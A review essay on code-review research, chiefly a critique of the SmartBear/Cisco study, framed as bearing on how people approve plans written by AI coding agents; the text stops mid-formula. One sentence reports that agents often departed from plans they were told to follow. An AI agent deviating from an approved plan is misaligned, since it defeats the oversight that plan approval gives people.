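# How author-written descriptions and change size affect code review, and what this predicts for approving AI-written plans

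## What is code review, and how is its effectiveness measured?

In code review, a developer other than the author checks a proposed change to software before it joins the product. Companies and open-source projects rely on it, and the research literature is large. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, by Yang, Gao and colleagues, covers 327 studies published between 2013 and 2025. Before the review, the author decides how much code to submit at once and what to write about it. Software engineering researchers have long asked whether these choices affect what the reviewer catches. The question is now also relevant to AI systems, which write long plans, with summaries, for people to approve before any work starts.

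### One small review

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, and a customer complains about being charged for delivery on an order of exactly 50. A developer finds the line that checks whether the total is greater than 50, edits it to "50 or more", adds an automatic test, and submits the edits for review. A set of edits submitted together is called a change, or a pull request on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code.

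The reviewer has a diff and a description to read. The diff shows which lines the change adds, removes or alters, usually with the old version in red and the new one in green. In the description, the author explains what the change does and why, for example that orders of exactly 50 euros now ship free, as the shop's terms promise.

The reviewer leaves two comments, each attached to a line of the diff. In the first, the reviewer asks the author to give the bare number 50 a name, so that the next developer knows what it stands for. In the second, the reviewer points out that the basket page makes the same comparison in a different file, which the author did not change, so customers will still see a delivery charge there. Nothing in the diff or the description points to the basket page, so the reviewer had to know the code to find this problem. The author fixes both problems and uploads a revised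 version, which the reviewer approves. Someone then merges the change, which means adding it to the shared code base.

Real reviews follow the same steps, with more people and more rounds. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) lists three decisions a reviewer can make: accept the change, reject it, or send it back for rework, which starts another round. The exchange normally runs through a tool such as GitHub or Gerrit, and the author and reviewer don't have to work at the same time.

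### From inspection meetings to review tools

The practice used to be much stricter. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) set out a procedure developed at IBM. It recommended a team of about four: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, plus the program's designer, its coder and a tester. They first studied the material alone, at a planned rate of about 125 lines of code an hour. Then they met, and a reader, usually the coder, paraphrased the program aloud at a planned rate of 150 lines an hour, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. Sessions stopped at two hours because Fagan had seen teams find fewer errors after that. The team looked only for errors, not for solutions. If the repairs touched more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

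Modern code review, as researchers call it, involves almost none of this. Reviewers set their own pace and order, and no procedure requires them to read every line. Fagan's design inspections opened with an overview for the whole team, but now the written description is often a reviewer's only introduction to the change.

Some of the lost formality may not have helped catch defects. In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) followed 88 inspections over 18 months on a real project at Lucent Technologies, a telephone equipment maker, and randomly varied the number of reviewers and sessions. Neither made a significant difference to the number of defects found, which depended far more on who reviewed the code, who wrote it and the code itself. But the reviewers still prepared alone and met to hear a reader paraphrase the code, so the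 experiment doesn't show what happens when people skim a diff between other tasks.

### What reviewers mostly find

The two comments in the shop example are about different kinds of defect. The problem with the basket page is a functional defect, which means the software behaves wrongly. The unnamed 50 is a maintainability defect, which doesn't affect the customer but makes the code harder to understand or change.

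Most of the defects reviewers find affect the code's maintainability, not the program's visible behavior. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 388 defects from nine reviews at one software company and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75% had no effect on visible behavior. Excluding false alarms, the share was 77% at the company and 85% among the students. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) classified more than 1,400 changes made during review in two projects, rather than reviewers' comments. Between 69% and 81% of the changes concerned maintainability, depending on the sample. The pattern is among the most consistent in this literature, and it also appears at Microsoft, where *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird) found that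 14% of 570 review comments concerned functional defects.

Maintainability defects are worth catching. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two versions of the same system in which adding a feature took 28% longer in the badly structured one. But a count of "defects found" that doesn't separate maintainability defects from functional ones consists mostly of problems with names, comments and structure. The percentages also cover only the defects that reviewers found. Reviewers may have overlooked functional defects, or few may have been left to find, since developers in the company that Mäntylä and Lassenius observed had already tried out their own code before the review.

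### The measures

For anyone who wants to know whether review catches faults, the number to have is the detection rate:

detection rate = defects the reviewers found ÷ defects present before the review

Fagan used the same ratio under the name "error detection efficiency". He reasoned that if an inspection is known to find half of all errors and has found ten, about ten remain. The ratio is hard to calculate for ordinary code because nobody has a list of all the defects in it.

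Fagan's own best figure is an upper limit, because it counts only the errors that somebody found. He reported an efficiency of 82% for a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, the programmers' own tests found another 8, and acceptance testing and six months of use found none. The 82% is therefore 38 out of 46. If another ten errors per thousand statements went unnoticed, the true rate was 38 out of 56, or 68%.

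Because the detection rate is so hard to get, most studies report something easier.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Defects found, divided by defects present | How much reviewers miss | Anything at all, if the number present is unknown |
| Defect density | Defects found per thousand lines reviewed | Where reviewers report more faults for the amount of code | Whether a low figure means clean code or a poor reading |
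| Number of comments | A count from the review tool | How much reviewers wrote | Whether the comments concern defects |
| Useful comments | The author's rating, or a later edit close to the comment | Whether the author got something out of the review | Defects on which nobody commented |
| Escaped defects | Faults reported after the change passed review, often after release | Part of what got through | Whether a reviewer could have caught them; faults nobody reported |
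| Merge decision | Accepted or rejected | Whether the reviewer was satisfied | Whether the reviewer was right to be |
| Time to merge | The interval from submission to merge | How fast the process runs | How long anyone spent reading |

The usefulness of review comments can stand in for effectiveness, but it takes some work to measure. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird asked seven Microsoft developers to rate 145 comments on their own changes, and the developers rated almost 69% as useful or somewhat useful. The researchers then labelled a larger set by hand, built an automatic classifier using signs such as whether nearby lines changed afterwards, and ran it on about 1.5 million comments. Turzo and Bosu cite earlier studies in which code authors marked between 20% and 44% of reviews as not useful.

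The measure reflects the author's point of view. The developers in Bosu and colleagues' study gave no credit for questions that reviewers asked to understand the code, although understanding the code presumably helps a reviewer find its faults. Simple counts of comments are even less precise. In the two projects that Beller and colleagues studied, 7% to 35% of review comments led to no change, and 10% to 22% of the changes made during review were not a response to any recorded comment.

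The same review can score very differently on different measures, as a made-up example shows. A 400-line change contains ten functional defects. The reviewer writes 20 comments: twelve on maintainability defects such as unclear names and missing explanations, six questions, and two that identify functional defects. The author finds 14 of the 20 comments useful, or 70%, about the same share as developers at Microsoft did. The review looks diligent when measured by the number of comments and the share found useful. But it detected only 20% of the functional defects, and the other eight go into the product.

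Defect density, the measure used in a widely quoted study at Cisco, does not show what share of the defects a reviewer found. The first reviewer found two functional defects in 400 lines, which is 5 per thousand. Another reviewer who finds the only two functional defects in a cleaner 400 lines also scores 5, but with a detection rate of 100%. Including the first reviewer's twelve maintainability defects would raise that reviewer's density from 5 to 35, even though the quality of the review would be the same.

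Time to merge is a flawed measure because most of it may be waiting. A change can sit in a queue for two days and get two minutes of attention. Some researchers adjust for size and call a review "rushed" if it went faster than 200 lines an hour. This identifies reviews too quick for a full reading, but a slower rate doesn't show that the reviewer spent the time reading.

### Two ways to study review

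The detection rate is hard to measure when the number of defects in the code is unknown. Planted-defect experiments solve this problem, and no other design gives both a true detection rate and a clear cause for differences in it. Researchers insert known defects into code, give it to participants and count how many defects they find. They can also vary one thing at a time. If they randomly assign participants to review either a long or a short change, then a difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce is due to the length.

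Experiments with planted defects are less realistic than everyday code review. They usually have few participants, the code is short and unfamiliar, and a researcher thought up the defects. People also try harder when they know someone is watching. To allow for this Hawthorne effect, Fagan's 1976 study drew a control sample from work done after inspections had become routine.

Repository studies use the records that review tools keep of real changes, sometimes millions of comments, left by developers who did not know that anyone would study them. But these records need checking before anyone relies on them. Beller and colleagues examined more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code and found two that reviewed every change.

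The larger problem is confounding, where a third factor affects both things a study compares. Porter and colleagues list four conditions for saying that A causes B: A comes first, A and B are correlated, no other factor explains the correlation, and there is a mechanism by which A could produce B. Repository studies usually fail to rule out other factors. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that unreviewed edits are twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones. Review may remove the defects, or people in a hurry may both skip review and write worse code. Change size is also confounded, because large changes are more often new features and small ones are more often repairs.

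A well-regarded study by McIntosh and colleagues linked weak participation in review to defects that users met after release. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) reran the analysis on the original data from Qt, a software toolkit, and then on Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review depended on which release and variables the researchers chose, and models that left out review fitted as well or better. A component's past defects, size and authorship predicted defects more consistently. Changes that nobody discussed, for example, tended to be in files with a long history of defects, so a lack of discussion could be correlated with later defects without causing them. These results are good evidence that a correlation in repository data should not be read as an effect. They do little to show that review is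 useless, since Chrome requires a review of every change and the data mostly compare more review with less.

The Lucent experiment combined features of the two designs. It used real code and professional reviewers, and its random assignment supports conclusions about cause. But nobody had planted the defects, so Porter and colleagues could count only those that the inspections found.

### Plans and plan mode

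A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code base, edits files and runs commands with little step-by-step direction. Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent explores the code and writes a plan, a document listing the steps it proposes to take. A person then approves or revises the plan before the agent edits anything. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) names Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as agents with such a mode, and xAI's *Plan Mode* documents another. To add a new element to a web page, for example, the agent reads the neighbouring files, traces where the data come from, and then lists the files it intends to modify and how.

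According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. The user can then check each edit separately or let the agent proceed in "auto mode", where a second AI model screens its actions and the agent stops making routine requests for permission. In auto mode, the plan may be the last thing a person looks at before the code is written.

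Approving an AI-written plan resembles code review in that someone other than the author reads a proposal, often a long one, and decides whether it goes ahead. But a plan is like a change description that the reviewer reads before there is any diff to check it against, and the eventual diff may not follow the plan. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which agents frequently departed from the plans they had been told to follow.

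## What did the Cisco study find, and how far can its numbers be trusted?

Many software teams try to keep a change below 200 to 400 lines, a rule that goes back to a single study. SmartBear, a company that sells code review software, ran the study with a team at the network equipment maker Cisco and finished in May 2006. Jason Cohen, SmartBear's founder, presented the results in a free book, *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*. The study is a fair record of the defects Cisco's reviewers wrote down, but it doesn't count the defects they missed, and most of the advice people take from it is about missed defects.

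### Ten months at Cisco

The Cisco team made MeetingPlace, an audio and video conferencing system. Cohen summarised the study's design in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. For ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change before it entered the shared code base. They completed 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines in total. They used SmartBear's own tool, Code Collaborator, which showed the old and new code side by side, let reviewers attach comments and defects to a line, and automatically recorded the lines, hours and defects. They held no meetings, and a review ended only when every reviewer agreed that no defects remained.

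These totals give an average of 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the maximum Cohen later recommended. A few very large changes probably account for much of that. SmartBear dropped changes of more than 10,000 lines from the analysis, as McLoughlin (2013) noted in *Code review study*, a post to a developer mailing list.

The defect results are based on far fewer than 2,500 reviews. Conley's *The Importance of First Impressions* and an earlier post on the same blog go through the book's chapter on the study in detail. After paring down the data, SmartBear judged the tool's defect records too unreliable to use, so it drew 300 reviews at random and counted the defects by reading the discussion in each one. It found none in 61% of them, which leaves about 117 reviews with any defects. The company's summaries for customers cite the 2,500 reviews but don't mention the sample of 300.

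SmartBear defined a defect as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. A badly worded comment can therefore count as a defect, and Cohen told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that this is why he includes comments in the line count. If Cisco's reviewers were like the ones Mäntylä and Lassenius studied, most of the defects they found concerned maintainability.

### Size, speed, time and defects per hour

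The reviewers found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines. In reviews where they found any, the density was spread fairly evenly between 10 and 130.

Defect density was highest in small reviews. Below 200 lines it was often several times the average, and above 200 it dropped steeply. Cohen concluded that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. The boundary is less sharp than this rule suggests. SmartBear's white paper *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* places the drop beyond 300 lines in its text, but at 200 in a graph caption, which also describes density as "almost zero after 400". It is also unclear how to count the lines. MacIver (2016), in *Review of a book that reviews (code) reviewing*, could not tell whether the limit meant 200 added lines or a diff of 200 lines. A change that replaces 150 old lines with 150 new ones is within the limit if only added lines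 count, but well over it if the whole diff counts.

Slower reviewers recorded more defects per line. Those who read fewer than 400 lines an hour had above-average defect densities, and 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour had below-average densities. SmartBear advises staying under 300 to 500 lines an hour, which is still two to three times the pace Fagan planned for inspection meetings. Cohen thinks that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour isn't really looking at the code.

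The comparison behind the speed limit is biased because review speed and defect density are both calculated from the number of lines. Suppose two reviewers each spend an hour and find six defects, one in 300 lines and the other in 900. The first reviews 300 lines an hour and finds 20 defects per thousand lines, while the second reviews 900 lines an hour and finds about 7 per thousand. The slower reviewer looks three times as effective, although both found the same number of defects in the same time. Finding many defects may also be what makes a review slow, since writing them up takes time.

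The third piece of advice, to stop after 60 minutes or at most 90, follows largely from the limits on size and speed. In his AgileConnection summary, Cohen reasoned that if nobody should review more than 400 lines, or go faster than 400 lines an hour, then nobody should review for longer than an hour. He thought that arriving at such a well-known limit made the whole study more credible. In the white paper, SmartBear starts instead from the time limit, reasoning that reviewers tire after 60 to 90 minutes and so probably can't get through more than 300 to 600 lines. Size is speed multiplied by time, so any two of the limits determine the third, and their agreement doesn't confirm any of them. MacIver wondered whether the 200-line limit was only the time limit in another form.

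There is separate evidence that reviewers tire. Cohen wrote that SmartBear's own data supported the time limit, but when he plotted defects found over time in a later book chapter, O'Reilly's *A Developer Does a Little Code Review*, he used data that Dunsmore published in 2000. Dunsmore's readers found about one defect every ten minutes for the first hour, then the rate dropped suddenly.

SmartBear reported that reviewers find about 15 defects an hour whatever the size of the change, except that very small changes sometimes yield more. It based this on 94% of reviews having a rate below 20 an hour. But 61% of the sampled reviews found no defects, so their rate was zero. If both percentages describe the same sample, these reviews make up about two thirds of the 94%. In that case, the data show an upper limit on the hourly rate but provide little evidence about whether it is steady. Conley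 also objected that one would expect the rate to depend on how good the code is and how experienced the reviewer is.

### Why falling density does not prove falling detection

Cohen used defect density to measure how effective a reviewer was. He justified this with the example of two reviewers who read the same code, where the one who finds more defects has clearly done better. But in nearly every comparison at Cisco, the reviewers read different code. SmartBear itself notes that density counts the defects found, "not how many there are", so a higher density could mean that the code had more defects, not that the reviewer was more effective.

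Suppose a reviewer finds 6 defects in a change of 1,000 lines. The density is 6 per thousand lines, well below the Cisco average. The review would appear at the same point on the chart whether the change contained 30 defects and the reviewer caught 20% of them, or it contained only 6, because large changes hold more routine code, and the reviewer caught them all.

Large changes often contain more routine code. McLoughlin's example is replacing the function name `assertEquals` with `assertEqual` across a project, which can touch thousands of lines and still be safer than a one-line fix to code that nobody fully understands. He thinks SmartBear dealt with this problem only by excluding changes of more than 10,000 lines. According to Duerschmid in *Modern Code Review*, an online textbook, Cohen's book acknowledges that 400 lines of well-documented interface can take less effort to review than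 50 lines of a complicated parallel algorithm.

Defect density also depends on the kind of code. Cohen's rule of thumb is to expect at least 50 defects per thousand lines in new code and perhaps 20 to 30 in mature code. By his figures, density can double even if reviewers do equally well.

Even without any difference in the code, dividing by size produces a downward curve. Imagine that reviewers find three defects in every change, regardless of its length:

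| Lines in the change | Defects found | Defects per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 30 |
| 200 | 3 | 15 |
| 400 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3 |

Defect density falls by 90% while the number of defects found stays the same. On a chart scaled to fit densities of 130, a density of 3 looks close to zero. Very short changes exaggerate the fall, because one defect in ten lines is a density of 100 per thousand lines. The curve would fall steeply and then flatten into a long tail, much like the one SmartBear published.

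The pessimistic account of large changes may still be right. If the 100-line change contains only three defects, the 1,000-line change contains thirty, and reviewers found three in each, the detection rate fell from 100% to 10%. That may well have happened at Cisco, but the curve would look the same if every change had three defects and the reviewers found them all.

SmartBear's other results make the curve even harder to interpret. Defects per line equal defects per hour divided by lines per hour. SmartBear reported that defects per hour did not depend on the size of the change, and Conley reported no clear relation between size and reading speed, or lines per hour. If both were exactly true, density could not fall with size. A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour at 400 lines an hour finds 37.5 per thousand lines in a change of any length. At least one of the three findings must hold only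 roughly. According to the blog post *Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs*, defects per hour decline above 300 lines, which would fit the size curve but contradicts the book's statement that the hourly rate is constant.

### Changes that authors explained in advance

In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added notes for the reviewers before they started, separate from the comments in the code. In these notes, authors told reviewers which files to look at first and defended the reasons and methods behind each edit. Cohen called this "author preparation", and the results surprised him. In reviews with at least one such note, defect density never exceeded 30 defects per thousand lines and was most often zero. Density varied widely in reviews without notes.

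Part of this is less striking than it sounds, since most of the sampled reviews found no defects anyway. The absence of high defect densities is harder to attribute to chance. If 15% of the 300 sampled reviews had notes, a group of about 45 typical reviews would have included roughly 15 with densities above 30, but the reviews with notes included none. Reviews with notes therefore probably did differ from the others, and the dispute is about why.

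Cohen gave two explanations. The optimistic one is that authors who go back over their changes to explain them to a colleague notice and correct their own mistakes before the review, so there are fewer left to find. The pessimistic one is that the notes make reviewers less critical, turning the review into what Cohen called "a matching game". If an author writes that a certain line calls a certain function, the reviewer confirms that it does and never asks whether the program should call that function.

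SmartBear read a sample of annotated reviews to choose between the two explanations. In many of them, reviewers disputed the author's notes or raised problems in other parts of the code. Cohen took this as clear support for the optimistic explanation. SmartBear went further in the white paper, writing that the evidence "definitively showed" careful reviewing and fewer bugs.

The check isn't enough to support that conclusion. It shows that notes don't make every reviewer uncritical, which rules out the most extreme form of the pessimistic explanation. But a reviewer who argues about one note may still accept the next too easily, and the discussion won't show any defect missed as a result. SmartBear would have needed to know what the reviewers missed, or at least to compare them with reviewers who had no notes. Cohen didn't report how many reviews contained arguments. Conley wanted to know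 how often reviewers found defects in the lines that authors had annotated, but the book doesn't give that figure.

The sample size is also odd. Cohen described a random sample of 300 reviews with author preparation, but only 15% of the 2,500 reviews, or 375, had any, so the sample would have covered four fifths of all such reviews. He may have meant the 300 reviews already drawn for counting defects, in which case only about 45 of them would have had author preparation.

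SmartBear did not test other explanations. Careful authors may both write notes and make fewer mistakes, without either causing the other. Authors also have more reason to annotate a long change than a short one, and a long change has a lower defect density even when reviewers find just as many defects in it. In an email to Conley, Cohen made a much weaker claim than the white paper does, conceding that the conclusion did not come from a controlled experiment and suffered from selection bias.

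Cohen's two explanations can also both be true. Suppose a change starts with ten defects. Without notes, the reviewer finds five and five get through. With notes, the author corrects six while writing the notes, and the reviewer, now less critical, finds one of the remaining four. The reviewer's detection rate falls from 50% to 25%, but only three defects get through instead of five. To decide whether to require notes, a team would therefore have to count the defects that escaped review, because the density of defects found in review doesn't show whether fewer escaped.

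Conley leaned towards the pessimistic explanation, based on his experience of being guided through other people's work. He proposed giving some developers a piece of code with the author's notes and others the same code without them, then comparing how many defects each group found. Because both groups would review identical code, the test would separate the notes' effect on the reader from any self-correction by the author. Experiments on framing have since pursued the same idea.

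Cohen concluded from the low defect density of large changes that reviewers were missing defects, but from the low density of annotated changes that there were few defects to find. Either conclusion may be right, but density alone can't distinguish between these explanations. In the Dr. Dobb's interview, he also used density to identify risky code. He explained that teams are extra careful with such code and call out every little thing, so a high density reflects both the code and the reviewers' effort.

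### The "70 to 90 percent" figure

People often repeat that a review within SmartBear's limits catches 70% to 90% of defects. Among SmartBear's documents, this claim first appears in the white paper, which says that if you review 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes, "you should get a 70-90% yield". It explains that if there were ten defects, a reviewer would find seven to nine of them. The white paper gives no data or citation for this detection rate.

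The Cisco study can't be the source of the figure. Nobody planted defects in MeetingPlace or established how many it contained, so SmartBear couldn't calculate what share of them reviewers found. The figure is in the range that Fagan reported for formal inspections, and SmartBear may have taken it from that literature, but this is a guess. On the available evidence, the figure is only what someone at SmartBear expected.

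The predicted yield has since been presented as a finding of the Cisco study. SmartBear's current advice page, *Best Practices for Code Review*, still uses the cautious "should yield", two sentences after mentioning the study. Bitpipe's catalogue entry for a SmartBear white paper, *11 Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, drops the "should" and describes the yield as a result "according to a study by Cisco", without mentioning SmartBear.

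The size rule has also changed as others have repeated it. Atlassian's *code review best practices* credits Cisco and adds that most bugs are found in the first 200 lines. SmartBear compared reviews of different lengths, which doesn't show where in a long change the defects are found. *Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs* is more cautious in its text than in its title, and concedes that the right number of lines could be quite different for another team. But it still infers that more bugs were shipped from the fact that fewer defects were found per line, and that inference requires knowing how many defects there were.

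### The vendor's interest and the critics

SmartBear supplied the tool, used it to collect the data, analysed the data and published the book. It says it had a theory of lightweight review before the study began and wanted to test it. The Cisco team was also a satisfied customer. On a page of testimonials, SmartBear quotes the team calling Collaborator "the best product out there" and describing the results as joint findings.

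This commercial interest matters most for SmartBear's main argument for buying its product, which is that lightweight reviews find just as many bugs as formal inspections in a fifth of the time or less. Nobody carried out formal inspections of MeetingPlace for comparison, so the company compared its results with averages from studies of other software. According to Conley, the book admits that there was no control. The limits on size and speed are less obviously self-serving, since a team can follow them with any tool or none. But SmartBear sells automatic measurement, so it does benefit when customers believe they should be measuring lines per hour.

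Most early readers noticed the sales pitch and accepted the results anyway. *Code Review Tools*, a 2007 blog post about a search for review software, called the book the most interesting find of the search and judged that "the data really is on their side". Ganssle, a consultant on embedded systems, recommended it and was glad that the promotion stayed in the last chapter. MacIver had believed that code review was a poor way to find bugs, and the book changed his mind, though he thought that many of the studies it drew on were too small. These readers were comparing the book with anecdotes. The Cisco study was a real advance on those because it covered ten months of professional work on a commercial product, with every change reviewed and software recording the times.

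McLoughlin was less impressed. He thought the number of separate logical changes in a submission would predict the quality of its review better than the number of lines, and that "one logical change" was therefore the better rule. He had no data for this either, but his objection is the more serious one because it doesn't depend on SmartBear's motives. A line count leaves out how many separate changes a submission contains, and a disinterested researcher with the same data would have faced the same problem.

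More reviews would have made the curve smoother and the averages more exact, but they would not have shown how many defects the reviewers missed, and they would still have come from the same team and product. Keeping reviews to 200 to 400 lines is still a sensible habit, because a person cannot read 2,000 lines closely in an hour, but there is little evidence for that range as a measured threshold. A later paper, *Does Order Matter?* (2026), supports the worry about large changes but finds that very small ones are not necessarily the safest, and warns against aiming for any universal ideal size.

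## Do reviewers catch a smaller share of defects in larger changes?

Reviewers probably do catch a smaller share of defects in larger changes. In the best planted-defect experiment on this question, developers found 59% of the defects in a small change but 35% in two larger ones. The rest of the evidence is weaker than its volume suggests, because large changes contain more defects to begin with, and most company and open-source records can't be used to separate that effect from poorer reviewing. It is also unclear whether splitting a large change into smaller ones helps reviewers find more defects.

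### Reading speed

In the Personal Software Process, a training method for programmers, developers review their own designs and code before testing and log the defects they find at each stage. Researchers can use these logs to estimate a detection rate by dividing the number of defects found in review by the total number ever found. Like Fagan's figure for Aetna, this estimate is an upper limit.

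Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of such records, covering 371 and 246 programs. Reading speed was a significant factor in the share of defects a review removed, even after controlling for the developers' ability and other features of the process. At the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two thirds of those in their designs. Both figures are well below the 70% to 90% that SmartBear promises for reading at up to twice that pace.

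Kemerer and Paulk measured the share of defects caught, which avoids the bias in SmartBear's comparison of speed with defect density. But they did not assign reading speeds at random, and stopping to record defects may have slowed some reviews, as it may have at Cisco. The developers were also reviewing their own code, and a colleague who has never seen the code may need to read more slowly or may notice things the author can't.

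The study is about review speed, which bears on size only because reviewers have limited time. At 200 lines an hour, a 100-line change takes half an hour and a 1,000-line change takes five hours. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) cites an average of six hours a week for all of a developer's reviewing. A developer with that schedule will almost certainly read a 1,000-line change faster than Kemerer and Paulk would advise, or skip parts of it.

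### An experiment with planted defects

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) tested size directly. Fifty developers, 46 of them professionals, each reviewed three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor that none of them had worked on. They saw the old and new code side by side in a browser, took as long as they liked, and looked only for functional defects. The small change let users rearrange columns in a file browser. Of the two larger changes, A moved various file operations to a new programming interface, and B let users combine two kinds of text search. The researchers picked larger changes that touched about as many files as a typical commercial review.

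| | Small change | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Defects present | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Defects found, on average | 1.76 | 3.16 | 3.50 |
| Detection rate | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Defects found per thousand lines | 57 | 6 | 15 |
| Minutes spent, on average | 8.5 | 23.9 | 26.9 |
| Lines read per hour | 219 | 1,233 | 520 |

Dividing the paper's averages gives the densities and reading speeds in the table. SmartBear's measure, the density of defects found, can be misleading. From the small change to change A, the detection rate fell by two fifths, but this density fell by almost nine tenths. Much of that drop occurred because the small change had more defects per line to find, with three in 31 lines (97 per thousand) compared with nine in 490 (18 per thousand) in change A. Density also makes the reviews of change A look less than half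 as effective as those of change B, although reviewers found 35% of the defects in both.

The overall detection rates also depend on how hard the defects were to find, and the small change may have had easier ones. Baum and colleagues therefore compared how often developers found one type of defect, swapped arguments in a function call, in both the small change and change A. In the small change, a function expected a column's old position followed by its new one, but the caller passed the new position first. Of the 50 developers, 38 found this defect. Change A had two defects of the same type; 19 of the developers found one and 16 found the other.

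Because the same people reviewed both changes, differences in skill can't explain the gap. Twenty developers found the swapped arguments in the small change but missed the first of the two in change A, and only one did the reverse. Chance is also a poor explanation, since the largest p-value in the paper's four comparisons was 0.006.

The order of the reviews is a more serious concern, because everyone reviewed the small change first, as a warm-up, and tiredness could have lowered the results for the larger ones. Participants did tire or lose interest, spending an average of 30 minutes on the first large review and 21 on the second. But they found the swapped arguments in change A about as often when they reviewed it last as when they reviewed it second. Practice should also have narrowed the gap, since participants knew the tool by the time they reached the larger changes, and those who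 had just found one pair of swapped arguments had a reason to look for another.

The results include only 50 of the 92 people who submitted the first review. On average, those who dropped out had done worse on the small change and had less reviewing practice. Baum and colleagues expect that change size would have a stronger effect in a more representative group.

The 50 developers give a fairly good idea of how much people differ, but there were only three changes, all from one program. Size and complexity also rose together. Change B has half as many lines as change A but more complicated logic, which may be why reviewers found the same share of defects in both. The experiment also doesn't explain why reviewers did worse on the larger changes. They read those changes much faster, which fits Kemerer and Paulk's result, but they read change A more than twice as fast as change B without finding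 a smaller share of its defects. Change A contained a lot of moved code, which is quick to read. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the larger changes overloaded people or people just put in less effort than the task needed.

The experiment also differed from everyday review in ways that probably affect the detection rates more than the difference between them. Reviewers didn't know the code, couldn't ask the author anything, and faced far more defects than usual. One participant remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". A team that knows its own code might find much more than 35% of the defects in a seven-file change. According to Baum and colleagues, an earlier study of design inspections in industry, by Raz and Yaung (1997), also found higher detection rates when inspectors had less material to cover.

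### Defects that span distant pieces of code

Baum and colleagues call a defect delocalized if a reader can see it only by connecting several places in the code. The forgotten basket page in the online shop is one example. The swapped arguments are another, since neither the call nor the definition looks wrong by itself. A misspelled message or a missing boundary check is visible from a single place in the code.

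Their averages allow a separate detection rate for each kind:

| | Small change | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects visible in one place | 50% of 2 | 35% of 7 | 41% of 7 |
| Defects that span several places | 76% of 1 | 35% of 2 | 21% of 3 |

Reviewers did only moderately worse on local defects in the larger changes, but much worse on defects that span several places. This is plausibly because both halves of the defect in the small change were in neighbouring parts of a very short diff, while in a seven-file change a reviewer may have to remember a definition through several screens of unrelated code. However, the second row contains only six defects in total, so one unusually easy or difficult defect could change the pattern.

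If remembering is the difficulty, people with better working memory should find more delocalized defects. Forty-five participants took a standard working memory test, in which they memorised letters while solving sums. Their scores had a modest correlation (0.24) with the number of delocalized defects they found and practically none (−0.01) with the number of local ones. People with low scores rarely found many delocalized defects, though a high score did not guarantee success. This supports the idea that the two kinds of defect place different demands on reviewers, but it does not show that limited memory causes the effect of change size. If limited memory were the cause, people with low scores should have lost the most when the changes got larger, and Baum and colleagues found no clear sign of that.

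Review time was more strongly associated with finding defects than memory was. Across the three reviews, each additional 15 minutes was associated with about one more defect found. Conscientious reviewers may both take longer and find more, so making a hurried person wait 15 minutes wouldn't necessarily have the same result.

### What company and open-source records add

Records of real reviews cover thousands of changes. Most support the advice to keep changes small, but few measure anything close to the share of defects that reviewers catch.

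Czerwonka and colleagues report that at Microsoft, the share of comments that authors considered useful fell as the number of files in a change grew. The decline became noticeable only at 20 files or more, nearly three times as many as in Baum and colleagues' larger changes. The paper, a short summary of a conference talk, doesn't give the size of the decline. A lower share of useful comments can still mean more help for the author, since 20 useful comments out of 40 give the author more to work with than seven out of ten. Only about 15% of the comments in Czerwonka and colleagues' paper pointed to a possible defect, and the share was also low in Bacchelli and Bird's study.

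The decline may also have more to do with how well reviewers know the code than with the size of the change. When Microsoft reviewers commented on a part of the code for the first time, authors found 33% of their comments useful, compared with 67% by the third time. A 20-file change is more likely than a two-file change to include files the reviewer has never seen. If half of the comments concerned unfamiliar files, the overall rate would be about 50% instead of 67%, even if size itself made no difference.

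*Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) examined bugs that reviewers missed at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The researchers took 28,127 reviews from one year and used an algorithm called SZZ to identify changes that had introduced a bug. SZZ starts from a later fix and finds the earlier change that last touched the lines the fix removed or altered. By this method, 54% of the reviews had missed at least one bug. The risk of missing a bug rose with the number of lines and files changed, both for Mozilla as a whole and in each of the three modules that the researchers analysed separately. If the researchers used natural logarithms, doubling the number of lines added about seven percentage points to the predicted risk. All the factors in their models, including the reviewer's workload and experience, together explained only 12% to 17% of the variation.

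The risk would rise with size even if reviewers did equally well on every change. Suppose that a reviewer has the same chance *d* of catching each defect, and that a change contains *n* of them. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − *d*ⁿ

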